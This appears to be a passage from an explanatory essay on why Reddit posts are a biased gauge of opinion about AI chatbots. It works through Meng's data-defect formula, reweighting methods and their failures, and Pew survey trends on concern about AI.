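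A survey of all adults is a poor check on a claim about ChatGPT's users. Pollsters can report users' answers separately if they ask respondents whether they are users. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the June 2026 sample included 1,919 chatbot users and 1,568 non-users.

### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives a formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population:

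error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and holding the opinion. (This is a different ρ from the one that measures how alike two posts or two weeks are.)

Meng's formula follows from the definition of correlation. The gap between posters' average opinion and everyone's equals the covariance between posting and opinion, divided by f. Posting is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing by f gives the formula.

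Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, half of them are unhappy with it, and 10,000 post about it once each. Then f is 0.0001 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is:

0.005 × √(0.9999 ÷ 0.0001) × 0.5 ≈ 0.25, or 25 pp

So 75% of the posters are unhappy, compared with 50% of users, an error of 25 points. A random sample of n users has a typical error of σ ÷ √n, which is also 25 points when n is 4. The 10,000 posters are therefore about as informative as four users chosen at random, so their *effective sample size* is about four. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes how Meng calculates this number by matching the two errors.

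A correlation of 0.005 is large when so few people post. In the example, 7,500 of the 50 million unhappy users post, compared with 2,500 of the 50 million others, so unhappy users are three times as likely to post. Even if every poster were unhappy, ρ would be only 0.01.

Collecting more posts doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate. With 10,000 posters, the usual 95% interval would be 75%, give or take 0.8 points, and would miss the true figure by a wide margin. For the same bias, the estimate would be about 6 standard errors from the truth with 100 posters and 58 with 10,000. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives this pattern for election polls, showing that the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size if f and ρ stay the same. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

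Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) reports a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in the survey he studied and voting for Trump. At that correlation, a survey of 1% of the electorate, more than two million people, would understate Trump's support by about 2.5 points and be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Meng could calculate ρ because the election revealed the true vote. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that ρ can't be calculated from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people it left out. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains that researchers studying Covid vaccination could use official records. There is no official count of satisfied ChatGPT users, so researchers can use the formula to show how wrong an estimate from Reddit could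 be, but not to correct the estimate.

### When the bias cancels

A biased measure can still be useful for tracking change. If posts overstate unhappiness by 25 points in both July and August, subtracting one month's estimate from the other removes the bias. This requires ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ to be the same in both months.

If ρ rose from 0.005 to 0.006, the bias would increase from 25 points to 30, creating a false rise of 5 points. In the example, this would happen if unhappy users went from three times as likely to post to four times as likely, which is easy to imagine after an unpopular release.

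A change in f can also create a false shift. If the number of posters doubled to 20,000 and ρ stayed at 0.005, the bias would shrink to 17.7 points, so sentiment would seem to improve by 7.3 points. But ρ might also change. If every user became twice as likely to post, unhappy users would still be three times as likely to post as the others, so 75% of posters would still be unhappy. ρ would rise to about 0.007 and cancel the effect of the change in f. A jump in the number of posts therefore creates no false shift if it brings in happy and unhappy users in the same proportions as before.

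Even when posting habits stay constant, the bias doesn't cancel exactly if opinion really changes. The table assumes that unhappy users are always three times as likely to post.

| True change among users | Change among posters | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 30% unhappy | 43% → 56% | 13 pp |
| 50% → 60% unhappy | 75% → 82% | 7 pp |

Both true rises are 10 points, but the posts exaggerate the first and understate the second.

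Comparing *odds* (the unhappy share divided by the rest) does cancel the bias. In this example, the odds among posters are always three times the odds among users, so both rise by the same factor. For GPT-5, if 40% of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models were negative before the release and 50.3% after it, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.5. If posting habits were constant, the odds that a ChatGPT user was unhappy rose by the same factor. The unhappy share of users could then have risen from 20% to 27.5%, or from 5% to 7.4%.

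A 10-point fall in sentiment on Reddit could therefore reflect a change of 2 or 3 points among users, even if posting habits stayed constant, which is doubtful after an unpopular release.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification, which Gelman and colleagues applied to their Xbox surveys, averages the groups' negative shares according to each group's size in the population:

corrected share = sum of (group's share of population × group's negative share)

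Suppose a forum's posters are mostly under 30, while most of the assistant's users are older.

| Age | Share of posters | Share of users | Negative share among posters | True negative share among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 and over | 40% | 80% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Total | | | 42% | 15% |

The corrected share is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30%, or 34%. That is closer to the true 15% than the raw 42% is, but it still overstates dissatisfaction by 19 points. Unhappy people are overrepresented among the posters in both age groups, because they are three times as likely to post. The correction changes how much each age group counts, but not the mix of opinions among its posters. It would work fully only if posters and silent users of the same age had the same opinions.

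Adding more characteristics, such as education or occupation, helps only to the extent that they predict both posting and opinion. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. Here each younger poster counts as a third of a person and each older one as two people, so 1,000 posters carry as much information as 600 equally weighted ones.

The analyst also has to know which group each poster belongs to, but Reddit doesn't publish users' ages. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, trained a program to guess the age and gender of Twitter users, and whether an account belonged to an organisation. It used only the account's names, biography and photo, not the tweets, so it can't classify people as young because of the same angry slang that a sentiment study measures.

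Guessing ages from profiles is hard even for people. When three annotators sorted profiles into broad age bands, their average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57. Wang and colleagues compared the guesses with official population figures to estimate how likely each group was to be on Twitter, which improved their estimates of the populations of European regions. This test doesn't show whether the method would also improve estimates of opinion. The method would be harder to apply to Reddit, where many accounts have no real name, photo or biography.

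### When reweighting made predictions worse

*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reweighting improves predictions of outcomes that could be checked. The researchers used tweets from 6.06 million users in 2,041 US counties to predict four county statistics: deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health. Without reweighting, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.640.

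They then estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from their language, and reweighted the users to match the census.

| Characteristic used for reweighting | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |

Correcting for age, the characteristic on which Twitter users appeared to differ most from the population, did the most harm. The researchers also corrected for three combinations of characteristics, using two standard methods for each, and all six corrections did worse than no correction.

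They suggest two reasons. First, the program that estimated ages made users look too young. It put the median user in a typical county at 22, while Pew's surveys implied about 29 for Twitter users nationally. Few users seemed old, so those few received very large weights. Second, some counties had only about 100 users, so dividing them into ten age groups left many groups nearly empty.

The first remedy was *estimator redistribution*, which adjusts the estimated ages so that their distribution matches the known distribution for Twitter users nationally. It raised the correlation after correcting for age from 0.487 to 0.587, still below the 0.640 with no correction. *Adaptive binning* merges neighbouring groups until each has enough people. With the redistributed estimates and a minimum of 50 users per group, correcting for income raised the correlation to 0.674. *Informed smoothing* blends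 a county's estimated mix of users with its real population to keep the weights from becoming extreme.

Combining the three increased the variance explained by 53% for life satisfaction and by about 18% on average. These gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers tried many settings and kept those that predicted best.

Choosing settings this way requires a known answer to predict. An analyst reweighting posts about ChatGPT has no such answer to test against, so a few broad groups are safer than many narrow ones. The correlations measure how well the method distinguished one county from another, and a method could do that well while overstating unhappiness in every county.

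### Reddit's trend and Pew's

Surveys avoid much of this problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Pew has asked Americans six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026) give the results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

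| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between two surveys, one held on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the other from 31 July to 6 August 2023 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The 2021 wording was slightly different, with a short explanation of what AI programs do, but the wording was the same in 2022 and 2023, so it can't explain the jump. Two surveys eight months apart can't show whether ChatGPT, GPT-4 or something else caused it.

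Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the negative share of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46% between late 2022 and late 2025. If the rise was steady, about 15 points of it came after August 2023. Pew's figure stayed within 2 points of its 2023 level over that later period.

Both trends can be correct because the two sources measure different things. Pew asks about AI in daily life, including its effects on work, schools and the news. The Reddit measure records whether a post criticises or praises a particular model. A programmer who praises Claude but fears for their job would count as positive on Reddit and might tell Pew they were more concerned than excited. Someone who is excited about AI but complains that ChatGPT has become slower would count as negative on Reddit and positive in the Pew survey.

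The populations differ too. Pew's sample represents all US adults, about half of whom had never used a chatbot, and each person answers once. The Reddit series covers people from any country, and someone who posts ten times counts ten times. Pew's surveys are also too far apart to isolate a short episode such as the GPT-5 backlash, which fell between the surveys of June 2025 and June 2026.

Survey results differ when the questions differ. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans expected AI to be bad for society, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. People can also want AI developed and still worry about it. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked Americans in 82 weeks of surveys how much they supported or opposed developing AI. Average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale, although during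 much of that time about half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI.

The most direct way to check whether posts reflect people's opinions is to survey the people who wrote them. Joseph and colleagues did this for posts about Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and found many mismatches between the posts and the survey answers. Posts about a chatbot may match their writers' opinions better, since people have less reason to hide what they think of a product, but that study can't show whether they do.

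### Testing changes in the surveys

In Pew Research Center surveys, the concerned share rose from 50% in 2025 (5,023 respondents) to 52% in 2026 (3,488 respondents). Treating both as simple random samples gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the difference.

The true standard error is larger because Pew weights its respondents to match the population. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for its sample of 3,488, compared with 1.66 for a simple random sample of that size, which implies a design effect of about 1.2. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for the 2024 sample of 5,410.

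With a design effect of 1.4 in both years, the standard error increases to 1.3 points. The 2-point rise is then 1.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.13), so it isn't significant. But Pew rounds its percentages, and the unrounded rise could be from 1 to 3 points. A rise of almost 3 points would be significant, so an analyst would need the original data to be sure.

The change is much clearer among adults under 30, whose concerned share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 763 respondents under 30 for 2024, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, and the Kikuchi and colleagues report lists 569 for 2026, with a margin of 4.7. Dividing each margin by 1.96 gives the standard error for that year, and the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors is the standard error of the change.

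| Age | Concerned, 2024 | Concerned, 2026 | Change | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | +16 pp | 3.2 pp | 5.0 |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | +4 pp | 2.1 pp | 1.9 |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | −9 pp | 2.4 pp | −3.8 |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 0 pp | 2.5 pp | 0 |
| All adults | 51% | 52% | +1 pp | 1.2 pp | 0.8 |

The rise among adults under 30 and the fall among those aged 50 to 64 both remain significant after a correction for testing four groups. They largely offset each other, so the total barely moved.

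The membership of the under-30 group also changed by only about a sixth in those two years, as people turned 18 or 30. If nobody who stayed in the group had changed their mind, the concerned share would have had to be 96 points higher among the newcomers than among those they replaced, which is impossible when the starting level is 39%. Some of the people who were in the group in both years must have become more concerned.

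These age differences matter for platform data because Reddit's users are young. If Reddit users think like other people their age, weighting each age group by its use of Reddit gives a rise in the concerned share of about 5 points, from 47% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. The same calculation for all adults gives a rise of about 2 points. A shift on a platform can therefore be real among its users but much weaker in the country as a whole.

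Margins of error like Pew's cover only the randomness of sampling. Only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered the June 2026 survey, because the rest declined to join the panel, left it or skipped that survey. Meng's formula therefore applies to surveys like Pew's too. If half of all adults are concerned about AI, and concerned people are 10% more likely to respond, the survey's estimate will be 52.4%. That error of 2.4 percentage points is larger than the whole change from 2025 to 2026.

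Pew reduces this risk by starting from a random sample of addresses and weighting by age, sex, education, race, party, religion, internet use, volunteering and 2024 vote. Weighting by volunteering is useful because volunteers may also be more willing to answer surveys. But the weights can't correct for a difference in response rates between concerned and unconcerned people who are alike in all those ways. Pew still has an advantage over Reddit because opinions of AI probably affect who answers a general survey panel much less than they affect who posts about ChatGPT.

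### What platform data can add

Platform data can show a reaction within days. Reddit had about 180 usable posts a day about OpenAI's models around the release of GPT-5, while Pew measures concern about AI roughly once a year. Surveys can be fast too. *Support for AI Development* describes an automated system that surveys Americans every day, which gives comparable figures from before, during and after an event. But its question is about AI development in general, so it would probably miss a dispute over one model.

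Forums also provide more detail about individual products. If 3% of adults use a particular assistant, a survey of 3,488 will include about 105 of them, and the margin of error for that group will be around 11 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had 3,128 posts about Anthropic's models from the 55 days after Claude 4 was released. These posts show which features people praised and what went wrong for them, though they can't show what the average user thought.

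The strongest argument for platform data is that people can raise subjects no researcher has thought to ask about. A pollster writing questions in July 2025 would have had little reason to ask how people would feel about losing GPT-4o, yet signs of growing emotional reliance on the chatbot were detectable on r/ChatGPT by October 2024. Usage records could easily make this reliance seem unimportant. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, but they argue that how often people use a chatbot for something doesn't capture how much it affects them.

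Once posts have revealed a concern, a survey can measure how many people share it. In June 2026, Pew asked whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for loneliness. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% more to help. About three in ten weren't sure, and people without an opinion are the least likely to post on a forum.
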